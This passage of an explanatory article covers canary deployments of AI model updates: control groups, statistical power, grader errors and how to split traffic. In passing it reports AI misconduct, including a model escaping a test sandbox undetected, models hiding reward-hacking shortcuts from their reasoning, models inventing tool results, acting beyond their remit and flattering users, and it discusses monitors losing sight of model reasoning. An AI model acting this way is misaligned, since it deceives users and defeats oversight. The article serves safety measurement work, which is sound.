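# Canary deployments of AI model updates: comparing safety with a control group and detecting regressions

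## What is a canary deployment of a model update, and why does it need a control group?

In a canary deployment, the operator of an online service sends a small share of live traffic to a new version for a limited time, keeps the rest on the old version, and compares the two before deciding whether to release the change to everyone. Software companies developed the practice for ordinary online services, and companies that run chatbots and coding assistants now use it when they update the underlying language models. The name comes from the caged canaries that miners took underground, an idea that the physiologist John Scott Haldane put forward in the 1890s. Toxic gas overcame a canary sooner than a person, so a sick bird gave the miners time to leave.

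The usual terms come from *Canarying Releases*, a chapter of Google's guidance on running reliable services. The canary is the part of the service that gets the change, and the control is the rest. For an AI model, the canary is the share of live traffic that receives the updated model, and the control is the traffic that stays on the old model over the same period. A regression is a change for the worse that the update causes. Rollback means returning traffic to the old model.

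"Update" covers more than new models. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced complaints about the company's coding assistant in spring 2026 to a lower default reasoning effort, a caching bug and a line in the system prompt (the instructions a company puts before every conversation).

Whether an update is worse also depends on which model it is compared with. In October 2026 OpenAI updated GPT-6 Luna, the model behind the free version of ChatGPT, to make its answers shorter and less flattering. Infobae's *ChatGPT gratis responde más corto y adula menos, pero cometió más errores* (2026) gives the results of OpenAI's own tests. Answers became about 12% shorter, the score on a set of health questions fell from 50.4 to 48.2 out of 100, and factual errors rose on all six measures that OpenAI used. The update was a regression in accuracy from the version of three weeks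 earlier, but it still made fewer errors than the August model. A canary comparison normally uses the model now in service as its control, so it can detect regressions only relative to that model.

### Practices that resemble a canary

In a shadow deployment, which Google calls traffic teeing, the operator copies live requests to the new version and discards its responses. Users see only the old version's answers, so the new one cannot harm them. This is nearly as good as a live test for a search engine, but weaker for a chatbot, because the user's next message responds to what the old model wrote. The new model's replies never affect the conversation, so a harm that builds up over many turns may not appear.

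A canary has the same statistical form as an A/B test (two versions, two groups of users, one period), and Google's chapter treats canarying as a kind of A/B testing, but the purpose differs. A company that uses an A/B test to choose a product is looking for a gain, usually in what people like or how much they use the service. xAI ran its Grok 4.1 model against the previous one on live traffic in November 2025 and reported that users preferred the new model 64.78% of the time. The new model could have almost any rate of rare harm and still get that result. A canary is meant to detect damage, so it needs measurements that would reveal it.

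A staged rollout widens access step by step. In September 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra first to a limited set of organisations, according to its release notes (OpenAI, 2026), and Google opened Gemini 4 Argon first to selected cybersecurity workers, according to Xataka's *Google ha presentado Gemini 4 pero casi nadie puede usarlo* (2026). Staging limits exposure, but the company chose these early users because they differ from everyone else. If they receive fewer harmful replies than the general public, the difference may come from the users rather than the model. A canary can be one stage of a rollout if its users resemble those in the control group.

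### What the control group is for

Even without a control group, a canary reduces the number of requests that a faulty update affects. Google gives the example of a fault that makes 20% of requests fail. The overall error rate is 20% if the operator releases the faulty version to all traffic, but 0.20 × 0.05 = 0.01, or 1%, if the operator releases it to only 5% of traffic.

The same multiplication hides the fault from anyone who watches only the whole service, where 1% may look like ordinary noise, so the operator has to record results separately for canary and control. The dilution is more severe with AI models. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, measured misbehaviour in ChatGPT's live traffic across several of OpenAI's models. Hateful replies rose from 17.8 per 100,000 assistant turns (one turn is one reply by the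 model) under GPT-5.2 to 39.0 under GPT-5.4. If GPT-5.4 had first gone to 5% of otherwise identical traffic, the overall rate would have risen only about 6%, from 17.8 to about 18.9, even though the rate in the canary was more than double that in the control group.

So the operator must look at the canary separately and decide what to compare it with. One option is a fixed threshold. *Deployment guardrails for updating models in production*, documentation from Amazon's cloud business, AWS, describes a system that uses this approach for machine-learning models. The system moves a small portion of traffic to the new version, monitors it with preset alarms for a "baking period", and automatically reverses the change if an alarm trips. The sample settings in AWS's *Use canary traffic shifting* put 30% of capacity on the new version and wait 600 seconds.

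That is sensible for crashes and slow responses, where an engineer knows in advance what is intolerable. Choosing a threshold for hateful replies is much harder. An alarm set at 50 per 100,000 would not have gone off when GPT-5.4 doubled its predecessor's rate. An alarm set at 30 would have caught that change, but it would also have gone off the whole time GPT-5.1 was in use, because that model's normal rate was 38.0.

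A before/after comparison uses the old model's own record instead of an arbitrary number. The operator switches everyone to the new model and compares this week with last week. Google advises against this because time is one of the largest sources of change in any measurement. After a Monday release, for example, the operator may be comparing working days with a weekend. In AI deployments, Williams and colleagues found that the typical (median) variation in misbehaviour rates during a single model's deployment was larger than the typical change from one model to the next. Changes to system prompts during those deployments make this finding less certain, and in the categories that varied most, the change between models was larger. A before/after comparison might therefore still catch a very large jump, but only after the operator had exposed every user to it.

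A concurrent control group lets the operator subtract out the effect of changes in traffic. If *b* is the old model's base rate, *t* is the effect of that week's traffic changes, and *u* is the effect of the update, then the canary's rate is *b* + *t* + *u* and the control's is *b* + *t*, so the difference is *u*. The operator doesn't need to know *t* or its cause. This assumes that *t* is the same for both groups, which depends on how the operator divides the traffic.

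Comparing the canary with a control group can also hide problems that affect both. If a safety filter that serves both groups breaks, both get worse by the same amount and the difference between them stays at zero, so Google recommends keeping absolute standards alongside the comparison. In its chapter, Google also warns that one group can affect the other. For example, a client's first request may go to the canary, whose response changes the second request, which then goes to the control. This would happen constantly in a chat, which is one reason to keep each user on a single version.

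### An automated judge

*Canary Analysis Service* (Davidovič and Beyer, 2018) describes a shared system at Google that automated this comparison for hundreds of thousands of changes a day. The system does not modify the live service itself. A separate rollout tool applies the change to some machines, then gives the system a list of canary machines, a list of control machines and a time range. The system then runs a set of checks. Each check takes one measurement over time, such as the crash rate, from both the canary and the control, and uses a statistical function to return a pass or a fail. If any check fails, the whole evaluation fails.

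In every check, the service tests whether the canary is meaningfully worse than the control, not whether either is healthy in absolute terms. It does not report confidence scores or p-values (a p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the change had no effect). Its designers wanted one unambiguous verdict, so that dozens of rollout tools would not each have a different rule for interpreting a number.

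Much of this transfers to AI models, but two design choices transfer badly. First, where engineers have not configured a test themselves, the service learns from past releases which failures are typical and then ignores them. As Davidovič and Beyer acknowledged, an engineer who keeps retrying a bad release can make the system treat the fault as normal. A company can tolerate that for response times, but it would be hard to defend for advice about suicide. Second, the automatic tests check only for relative changes, such as whether a measurement has risen by more than 5%. Such tests work very poorly when the measurement is normally near zero, as it is for the most serious harms.

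### What changes when the release is a language model

When a web server fails, it returns an error code. Burns (2025), in *Safe Evaluation and Rollout of AI Models*, a conference talk from Microsoft, pointed out that AI releases rarely give such a clear signal of "working" or "broken". A new model or prompt makes some responses better and others worse. At the scale of live traffic, a grader usually judges them. The grader is another model or a classifier that labels replies as acceptable or not. Williams and colleagues used GPT-5 Thinking, one of OpenAI's own models, for all their labels. Every rate in their data, and in any canary that works the same way, measures only how often the grader flagged replies.

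Outputs also vary from run to run. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) explains that a language model computes a probability for each possible next word and then picks one at random according to those probabilities. During one of the faults it describes, the same prompt could work perfectly on one request and fail on the next. An engineer therefore cannot clear an update by trying a prompt once. The update changes how often something goes wrong, and estimating that frequency takes many replies.

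Detecting the harms that matter most takes a great many requests. Google's hypothetical fault affected one request in five, so a few dozen requests would expose it. In the live traffic that Williams and colleagues sampled, GPT-5.4 gave unsafe assistance involving self-harm in 3.7 of every 100,000 turns, or about one in 27,000. A canary's two aims therefore conflict, because sending the new model fewer requests protects users but also provides less evidence about rare harms.

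### Four possible outcomes

Because the evidence is a sample, the verdict can be wrong in two ways. A false alarm (type I error) is a report of a regression that does not exist, and its probability is written α (alpha). A missed regression (type II error) is a failure to report one that does exist, and its probability is written β (beta). The power of a test, 1 − β, is the probability that it detects a regression of a stated size.

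| | The update made things no worse | The update made things worse |
|---|---|---|
| Test reports a regression | False alarm (probability α) | Correct detection (probability 1 − β, the power) |
| Test reports no regression | Correct pass (probability 1 − α) | Missed regression (probability β) |

The operator sets the false-alarm rate, α, by choosing how large a difference will trigger the alarm. With α at 0.05, one harmless update in twenty fails its check. Besides delaying updates, false alarms can weaken the check itself. Google warns that operators may disable or ignore a canary process that is too noisy, and Google engineers have overridden a failed canary and shipped a broken release. Loosening the check reduces false alarms but lets more real regressions through.

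Statistical power is easier to overlook, because a passing result doesn't show whether the test had enough of it. Suppose an update doubles the rate of harmful replies about self-harm from 3.7 to 7.4 per 100,000, and the canary collects 10,000 replies. The expected number of harmful replies is 0.74, and if replies are independent, there is about a 48% chance that the canary contains none, so a pass is very little evidence that the update is safe.

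A confidence interval shows this by giving the range of values for the true difference that are compatible with the data. If a test were repeated many times, about 95% of its 95% intervals would contain the true difference. The update to GPT-6 Luna is an example, though the data come from offline tests, not a canary. According to Infobae, its score on OpenAI's mental-health test fell 3.05 points, from 51.73 to 48.68, with a standard error (the typical size of the sampling error) of about 0.97 for the new version. If the old version's score was equally uncertain and the two errors were independent, the standard error of the difference is 0.97 × √2 ≈ 1.37, and the 95% interval is 3.05 ± 1.96 × 1.37, or roughly 0.4 to 5.7 points. The interval excludes zero, so the drop is probably real, but it could be trivial or serious. Similarly, if a canary passes but its interval runs from a small improvement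 to a tripling of harm, the test has not ruled out a serious regression.

### Where the canary comes in a laboratory's release sequence

AI companies test updates on live users late in the release process. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published after OpenAI rolled back an update that had made ChatGPT excessively flattering, describes the company's process. OpenAI first runs offline evaluations of the candidate model on fixed sets of questions, and then internal experts spend time talking to it. Next come safety evaluations, which can block a launch and at that time focused on direct harms by malicious users. A small number of users then receive the model in an A/B test before full release. The live measurements that OpenAI listed were thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between two answers side by side, and patterns of use, so by the distinction drawn above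 the test is closer to a product test than to a safety canary. OpenAI said afterwards that it would treat behavioural problems, such as deception, as grounds for blocking a launch even when the A/B results look good.

Anthropic described a similar order in 2025: it uses benchmarks, safety evaluations and performance metrics, engineers make spot checks, and the update goes to small "canary" groups first. OpenAI has since added a deployment simulation before any user is involved. The company takes past conversations, removes the old model's reply and has the candidate model write a new one. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that the results already inform deployment decisions, but that the method cannot be expected to measure behaviour rarer than one in 200,000 messages.

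Some models never reach general release. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* (2026) reported that OpenAI decided in September 2026 not to release GPT-6.1 Astra. According to Xataka, the model had failed alignment tests because it carried on with tasks outside its remit without the user's permission. The earlier steps thus remove many of the large and obvious faults. A canary mostly has to find the faults they miss, which tend to be subtle, rare or dependent on real users, so its statistical task is harder than that of an ordinary software canary.

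The companies have not disclosed how well equipped their canaries are for that task. OpenAI describes the size of its test group as "a small number of our users". In 2026 Anthropic promised "soak periods" (a set time at one stage before the next) and gradual rollouts for changes that might make its coding assistant less capable, but it gave no figures. xAI disclosed that its live test of Grok 4.1 lasted two weeks, on a growing share of traffic. As of December 2026, no leading AI company appears to have published the size and length of its canaries along with the rule for stopping them.

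There may be no single figure to publish. Google's chapter ties the length of a canary to the pace of releases. It strongly advises testing one change at a time, and a team that does so can't run a week-long canary if it ships every day. Only 22 days separated the two October versions of GPT-6 Luna. But outsiders can't calculate the power of the test without the number of replies, the base rate and the stopping rule, so they can't tell how much it means that an update passed.

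## Which safety measurements are compared, and how reliable are they?

Nearly every safety metric in a canary is the fraction of examined replies that show some unwanted behaviour, which the operator calculates separately for the new model and the old one. The result depends on how the behaviour is defined and on who or what applies the definition, usually a grader. Mistakes in either can create a false difference between the two groups or hide a real one.

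### What the metrics count

The most direct metrics are graded rates of disallowed content. Williams and colleagues tracked 20 categories of misbehaviour in ChatGPT's traffic, 11 of which concern the content of replies, such as hate, graphic violence or encouragement of a user's delusions. If the rate rises, the new model is writing disallowed content more often, at least as the grader interprets the policy. The rate counts every flagged reply equally, so it can stay the same even if crude insults give way to threats. Graders also change. When the same researchers compared several models on OpenAI's hard test prompts, they had to recompute GPT-5's scores because OpenAI had altered the graders since that model's release. A canary avoids this problem if the same unchanged grader labels both groups.

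Most of the other nine categories are misaligned actions. For example, the model invents a tool's result or tells the user that it is working in the background when it is not. A rise in these categories can simply mean that the model had more opportunities for such actions. If an update makes a model use its tools 50% more often and misreport their results just as often per use, the rate per 100,000 turns rises by half. The per-turn rate matters because users do see more false reports, but an engineer needs the rate per tool call to find the cause.

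A grader can detect only failures that somebody has already described. GPT-5.1 introduced "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. A canary with the existing list of categories would have had no metric for this. According to РБК-Украина's *OpenAI обнаружила слепую зону безопасности ИИ* (2026), OpenAI acknowledges that its fixed safety tests have the same limit and detect regressions only in risks the company already knows about.

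Refusals of harmless requests should also be compared, because refusing more is the easiest way to improve all the other measurements. For example, a model that refuses every question about medication gives no dangerous advice about it. A rise in these refusals suggests that the update has made the model overcautious, but the count depends on someone's judgment of which requests were harmless, and a user who rephrases a refused question twice may add three refusals to it.

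Refusals also affect other rates, because a rate changes depending on whether refused runs are counted. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) describes a test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, of a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards switched off. In 45% of the attempts it carried out, the model escaped from a weakly protected simulated sandbox, an isolated environment, without setting off an alarm. But it refused in 64% of all runs, so only about 16% of all runs (0.36 × 45%) ended in an undetected escape. The 45% is the better guide to how well the model evades an alarm once it tries.

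Classifier flags come from small, fast models that many companies already use to screen live messages and that can cover all traffic at little extra cost. More flags in the canary than in the control group suggest that the new model behaves differently, but the difference may be harmless. For example, the new model may quote users more often, or describe a danger in more detail when warning against it. Classifiers can also lose accuracy unnoticed. Leong (2026) points out in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* that a classifier whose accuracy has fallen from 95% to 80% looks normal until someone compares its output with correct labels, which rarely arrive in real time. An automatic alarm on the classifier's scores helps only partly. The one Leong tested had 5.4 times its usual false-alarm rate on mixed traffic unless it was recalibrated on that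 traffic.

Leong also found that reasoning models used as graders can return an empty answer if their output limit is too low, because they use all of it on reasoning. The surrounding software may then record a default score. With a limit of 16 tokens (word fragments), three such models returned no valid score in 100 attempts each. If the default is "safe", a grader that fails this way makes the canary look completely safe. The operator should therefore count missing scores separately in each group.

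User reports can reveal faults that no grader is looking for, but they depend on the user noticing, and someone whose delusions the model has encouraged is unlikely to complain. Publicity about an update may also lead people to report more if they can tell that they have it, and comparison with the control group does not remove this effect because its members still have the old version. Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings are quicker to give, but they measure approval, which can rise because a model has become more flattering. Thumbs-down ratings may also increase only because the new model has stopped doing something it should never have done.

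### Measuring conversations that are very rare

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives the company's estimates of how often three kinds of conversation occur.

| Possible sign in the conversation | Share of users active in a week | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicidal planning or intent (for messages, also suicidal thoughts) | 0.15% | 0.05% |
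| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

OpenAI warns that, because these conversations are so uncommon, small differences in measurement can change the reported numbers significantly. A share of 0.01% is one message in 10,000, so a classifier that wrongly flagged one in 10,000 of the other messages would double the estimate. OpenAI compares the problem to screening for a disease that affects one person in 10,000. A test that is right 99% of the time would flag about 100 healthy people for each sick one. The company accepts some false positives because a stricter system would miss too many relevant conversations.

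These figures describe users, but a canary must also measure how often the model answers such users badly. One system finds the conversations and another grades the replies, so errors in either affect the result. Different methods can give quite different estimates of the same change. OpenAI estimated that its October 2025 update to GPT-5 reduced unsatisfactory replies in difficult mental-health conversations by 65% in live traffic. On a fixed set of more than 1,000 such conversations, automated grading rated 92% of replies acceptable, up from 27%, which means unacceptable replies fell by 89%, from 73% to 8%.

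Part of the gap may come from how OpenAI chose the test cases. According to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the company built these tests around cases that its existing models handled poorly, and the error rates do not represent average traffic. Almost any different model would look better on questions selected because the old one failed them. A canary on ordinary traffic does not have this bias, so it is worth running even after excellent test results.

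Human raters also disagree about some cases. Clinicians who rated ChatGPT's replies for OpenAI agreed with one another 71–77% of the time on whether a reply was desirable. A grader's accuracy on these subjects is measured against human judgements like these, so the "true rate" in the calculations below is partly a convention.

### How grader errors weaken the comparison

A grader makes two kinds of error. Its sensitivity is the share of harmful replies that it flags, so low sensitivity means missed harm. Its false-positive rate is the share of acceptable replies that it flags by mistake. Together they determine what the operator sees:

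observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + false-positive rate × (1 − true rate)

Suppose an update doubles the true rate of some harm from 10 to 20 per 100,000 turns, and the grader has a sensitivity of 90% and a false-positive rate of 0.1%. Under the old model, the grader correctly flags 9 turns per 100,000 and wrongly flags about 100, so the observed rate is about 109. Under the new model, it correctly flags 18 and still wrongly flags about 100, so the observed rate rises only 8%, to about 118, although the true rate doubled.

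With a perfect grader, the operator would need about 235,000 independent turns in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the doubling at a 5% false-alarm rate (a later section explains the formula). With this grader, the operator needs about 2.2 million in each group, roughly nine times as many.

False positives cause nearly all of this loss of power. A grader that missed half of the harmful replies but never flagged an acceptable one would show a rise from 5 to 10 per 100,000, which is still a doubling and could be detected with about 470,000 turns per group. So a grader for comparing rare harms should usually have a high threshold for flagging, even if it misses more of them. A filter that protects users needs a low threshold, so a company that reuses its filter as its canary metric may lose most of the test's power.

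A measured rate also limits how high the grader's false-positive rate can be. The rate of 3.7 per 100,000 that Williams and colleagues found for self-harm under GPT-5.4 includes any mistaken flags, so their grader can have wrongly flagged no more than about 0.004% of the acceptable replies it checked. That is far better than the grader in the example, although it doesn't show how many of the 3.7 were genuine. To confirm directly, with 95% confidence, that a false-positive rate is below 1 in 100,000, reviewers would need about 300,000 replies that they had judged acceptable and the grader had not flagged.

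### Corrections that use human labels

If people label a sample of replies, the operator can estimate the grader's two error rates and run the formula backwards. This gives the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which dates from 1978 and has long been in use in epidemiology:

estimated true rate = (observed rate − false-positive rate) ÷ (sensitivity − false-positive rate)

In the example, (109 − 100) ÷ 0.899 recovers the true rate of 10 per 100,000. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies this correction to model graders and gives a confidence interval. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives the statistical properties of the corrected figure.

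The method works well when the thing being counted is common. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) applied it to scientific peer review, using GPT-5.4 to judge whether pairs of items from different reviewers were similar. On a calibration set of 164 pairs, the model correctly classified 61 of the 70 similar pairs (87.1%) and 91 of the 94 dissimilar pairs (96.8%). The study used these two rates to correct the model's verdicts on 65,704 pairs.

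A grader with the same error rates would be useless for measuring a rare harm. Three mistakes in 94 is a false-positive rate of 3.2%, or about 3,200 false flags per 100,000 turns, compared with 10 real cases. Even with the much better grader in the example, a small error in the measured false-positive rate would change the corrected estimate a lot. If the labelled sample put the false-positive rate at 0.11% instead of 0.10%, the estimated true rate would be about −1 per 100,000, and if it put the rate at 0.09%, the estimate would be 21. Reviewers would have to label about 100,000 acceptable replies to reduce the standard error of the false-positive rate to 0.01 percentage points.

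Prediction-powered inference instead starts from the rate that people found in a small labelled sample. It then adjusts that rate by the difference between the grader's rate on the full traffic and its rate on the sample. A refined version, PPI++, weights the adjustment to reduce statistical error, so a poor grader has less influence. Even a strong model can be a poor grader. In *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026), GPT-5.2 agreed with human preferences between models' answers only 68% of the time.

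For rare harms, the labelled sample cannot be a simple random one, because at a rate of 10 per 100,000, a thousand random turns contain only 0.1 harmful replies on average. Having people check everything the grader flags is more practical. In the example, accurate reviewers would discard the 100 false flags per 100,000 turns, leaving confirmed rates of 9 and 18 per 100,000. The sample needed would then fall from 2.2 million turns per group to about 262,000, and the reviewers would read only about 600 replies in total. If they wrongly upheld one false flag in ten, the operator would need about 455,000 turns per group, still about a fifth of the original figure. But reviewers who see only flagged replies won't find the harmful ones that the grader missed.

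### When the grader's errors differ between the models

This analysis assumes that the grader has the same error rates on both models. Its false positives then add about 100 per 100,000 to each model's rate and cancel out of the difference, leaving only extra noise, and a larger sample can reduce the effect of that noise. If the error rates differ, the measured difference is biased, and more data only narrows the interval around the wrong value.

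The changes do not have to be large, as three versions of the example show. Sensitivity is 90% in all three, and all rates except the false-positive rate are per 100,000 turns.

| What the update does | True rate, old → new | False-positive rate, old → new | Observed rate, old → new |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubles the harm; grader equally wrong on both | 10 → 20 | 0.10% → 0.10% | 109 → 118 |
| Leaves the harm unchanged; more false positives | 10 → 10 | 0.10% → 0.11% | 109 → 119 |
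| Doubles the harm; fewer false positives | 10 → 20 | 0.10% → 0.09% | 109 → 108 |

So a harmless update with slightly more false positives looks worse than one that actually doubles the harm. In the last row, the harmful update looks like a small improvement.

An update can cause such a shift just by changing how the model writes. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) tested graders for 12 kinds of bias, including length and sentiment bias, and found that these biases persist even in strong models. OpenAI's o4-mini had a bias score of 30.5 for length, against 12.3 overall. The newer of the two October versions of GPT-6 Luna gave shorter answers, so a grader with a length bias could have made different mistakes on each version even if they were equally safe.

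*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) examines what happens when researchers estimate a grader's errors on one model and use the same correction for another. It measures grader quality with Youden's J, the sensitivity minus the false-positive rate, which is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one that guesses. On biology questions, one grader scored 0.38 on answers from Qwen 2.5 but only 0.09 on answers from Gemma 3. With a shared correction, a comparison on those questions showed a negative difference in accuracy with high confidence, although the true difference was positive. In simulations with a weak grader whose quality differed greatly between the models, estimates with the shared correction were further from the truth than uncorrected ones. PPI++ performed much better because it used human labels for each model separately.

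Fiedler recommends checking J, and its difference between the two models, before trusting a corrected comparison. For rare harms, this check is necessary but far from sufficient. The grader in the table has a high J, about 0.9, in every row, but differences in J of only 0.0001 reverse the result of the comparison, and no ordinary validation set would detect them. Human review of the flags solves this problem if the reviewers do not know which model wrote each reply, because they discard the false flags from both groups. However, human review cannot correct a difference in sensitivity. If the new model's harmful replies are subtler and the grader catches 45% of them instead of 90%, a true doubling of harmful replies produces the same number of confirmed cases as before.

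### Graders that read the model's reasoning

Sensitivity is most at risk when the grader relies on the model's own account of what it is doing. Williams and colleagues gave their graders the chain of thought that many current models write before answering, but only for misaligned actions, not for disallowed content. Some of their definitions require it. For example, a reply counts as containing "fabricated facts" only if the reasoning indicates that the model believed the information was untrue. When they withheld the reasoning in a test on public conversations, the average error in their estimates of misalignment rates rose from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1, though this difference could be due to chance.

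A model that stops mentioning misbehavior in its written reasoning scores better on measurements that rely on that reasoning, even if its behavior hasn't improved. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which this happened. The company had accidentally applied a penalty for taking shortcuts to the model's written reasoning. A shortcut here means satisfying the test of a task without properly doing the task. Open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61%, and the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

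Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), gives the details. The 61% refers to how often the reasoning contained terms related to such shortcuts. Over the same period, signs of shortcuts in the solutions themselves became 26% more common. If the number of shortcuts grew in line with those signs, then for every 100 at the start there were 126 at the end. About 89 of the original 100 appeared in the reasoning, compared with about 80 of the later 126. A grader that counted only the shortcuts mentioned in the reasoning would therefore have shown a 10% improvement, even though the total had risen by 26%. The run was small and not part of any production model. In a comparable run where the penalty could not affect the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, so the penalty is the likely cause.

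thezvi's *Gemini 4 Argon* quotes Google as saying that it avoids using its monitors' output as a training signal. The same rule makes sense for canary graders. If a developer trains an update to avoid a grader's flags and then judges the update with the same grader, a lower flag rate may mean only that the model has learned what the grader misses.

Written reasoning may become less informative even without such mistakes. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that let monitors catch misbehaviour are weakening. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) write in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that some are weakening faster than they expected. According to 凤凰网科技, GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes without writing out any working, compared with about 6 minutes for the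 previous best model tested. Recent models are also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, although AISI gave no figures for how often this happens in ordinary use.

Models can change abruptly from one version to the next. Financial Express' *AI can explain how it 'thinks'* reports that GPT-6 Astra followed instructions to alter its reasoning in 60.9% of cases, against 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra also produced about half as many serious misalignment flags as Sol. This count alone cannot show whether Astra behaved better, because it would also have halved if behaviour had stayed the same and the monitor's sensitivity had dropped from 90% to 45%. Astra may well have behaved better, and it resisted several kinds of attack more strongly.

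OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) predicts that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they grow more capable. If so, the errors in successive canaries would tend to be in the same direction, and measured rates of deception could fall over a series of updates with no change in behaviour. Metrics that examine the finished work are less affected by this problem, and in Google's training run the solutions did show what the reasoning left out. But these metrics also have limits. The monitor that missed 45% of Claude Mythos 5.2's attempted sandbox escapes, compared with less than 15% for earlier models, was given only the model's actions.

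## How should traffic be divided to make the comparison fair?

Even with a perfect grader, the comparison goes wrong if the canary and control groups differ in anything besides the model. Subtracting one group's rate from the other's removes the effect of that week's traffic only if both groups get similar requests from similar people. Operators usually achieve this through random assignment, but they still have to choose whether to assign single requests, whole conversations, users or entire organisations.

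### Requests, conversations, users or organisations

The easiest method to build is to assign each request separately, sending each incoming message to the new model with a probability of, say, 5%. This is also statistically efficient, because the same people appear in both groups and most of the differences between them cancel out. With a chatbot, though, each model continues from the other's words, so nobody can tell which model caused a harm that built up over ten turns. According to *What is the Causal Effect of a Conversation?* (2026), randomising single turns identifies the effect of alternative messages at those points, given the history up to then, whereas a canary deployment is meant to measure the effect of talking to the new model throughout.

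Request-level assignment also exposes many more people. With a 5% canary, someone who sends 20 messages has about a 64% chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) of getting at least one reply from the new model. A routing fault at Anthropic in 2025 had a similar effect. In the worst hour, it sent 16% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests to the wrong type of server, but about 30% of the people who used Claude Code while the fault lasted had at least one message misrouted.

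Assigning traffic by conversation keeps each conversation on one model version. Chen, Malhotra and colleagues (2025), in *How can we assess human-agent interactions?*, used this method to compare versions of OpenHands, an open-source coding agent, so one developer could use several versions. That probably did little damage to their results, which rest on user ratings, because only 12.75% of users rated more than one session. Exposure to several versions would matter more for a chatbot that people use every day, especially one that carries memories between conversations. A user's conversations with the old model would then draw on memories that the new model had written.

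Assigning each user to one group avoids most of these problems and should normally be the default. The operator uses a hash function to turn each user's identifier into a number that looks random but is always the same for that user, then puts the users with the lowest 5% of numbers in the canary. *Building a User Foundation Model for the Open Web* (2026) describes an advertising system that assigned visitors by hashed identifier for a 50/50 test. Visitors who had opted out had no identifier that lasted from one request to the next, so the system assigned their requests one at a time. A chatbot that people can use without logging in has the same problem, and its operator should analyse logged-out traffic separately.

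Assigning traffic by user also permits more metrics. *Applying the Delta method in metric analytics* (2018) explains that the unit of assignment must be at least as large as the unit of measurement, because otherwise a single measurement mixes both versions. A company that assigns users can therefore measure users, conversations or turns. If it assigned conversations instead, it couldn't cleanly compare the share of users who become emotionally attached to the model.

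Some enterprise customers do not allow people in the same organisation to have different versions, so the operator has to assign each organisation to a single version. This also makes sense where colleagues share documents that the model helped to write, but it takes more turns to reach a given precision.

### Why twenty turns from one user are not twenty observations

Turns from the same user are correlated. Someone who gets a model to write one violent story will probably ask for another, so a second harmful reply to that user adds less information than a harmful reply to a different user would.

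Suppose that each user contributes *m* turns, that the result of each turn has variance σ², and that any two turns from one user have correlation ρ (rho). The variance of a user's total is then *m*σ² + *m*(*m* − 1)ρσ². Independent turns would give only *m*σ². The ratio of the two is the design effect, the factor by which the operator must multiply the sample:

design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ

For a rare harm, ρ is roughly the chance that another turn from the same user is harmful, given that one was. If that chance is 0.1 and each user contributes 20 turns, the design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.1 = 2.9, which nearly triples the required sample.

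| Unit of assignment | Turns per unit (*m*) | Correlation (ρ) | Design effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| User | 20 | 0.01 | 1.2 |
| User | 20 | 0.1 | 2.9 |
| User | 20 | 0.3 | 6.7 |
| Organisation | 10,000 | 0.01 | 101 |

In the earlier example, detecting a doubling of harm from 10 to 20 per 100,000 turns required about 235,000 independent turns in each group. With a design effect of 2.9, it requires about 680,000 turns from 34,000 users in each group. The operator could instead grade one turn from each of 235,000 users per group, which reduces grading but exposes about seven times as many people to the new model. AI companies do not appear to have published values of ρ for harmful replies, but each could estimate ρ from its own logs.

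The formula assumes that every user sends the same number of messages, but in practice a few heavy users send a large share. If the standard deviation of messages per user equals the mean, the *m* in the formula doubles to 40 and the design effect rises from 2.9 to 4.9.

Longer conversations may not help much either. *When Both Sides Adapt* (Li, 2026) models a conversation as a feedback loop, with one parameter for how strongly the user's next prompt depends on the last reply and another for how strongly the reply depends on the prompt. If their product is below 1, the estimated difference between models becomes more precise as conversations get longer. At 1, the variance of the estimate grows with the number of turns, and above 1 it grows exponentially. Li's model is deliberately simple, but it is a reason to add users to a canary before adding turns per user.

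The analysis can allow for the correlation by using cluster-robust standard errors, which treat each user (the "cluster") as one independent unit and estimate the sampling error from how much users differ, so the analyst doesn't have to know ρ. People who run A/B tests usually use the delta method instead, and *The equivalence of the Delta method and the cluster-robust variance estimator* (Deng, Lu and Qin, 2021) shows that the two are equivalent. *The Econometrics of Randomized Experiments* (2016) recommends calculating an average for each cluster and comparing those averages, which is more transparent. In a canary, that would give a person who sent two messages the same weight as one who sent two thousand, so it measures harm per typical user rather than per turn.

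Williams and colleagues avoided part of the problem by grading only the final reply in each sampled conversation. But they calculated the error bars on their rates as if every sampled reply were independent. One user can have several conversations in the sample, so the error bars are probably a little too narrow.

### Differences that have nothing to do with the model

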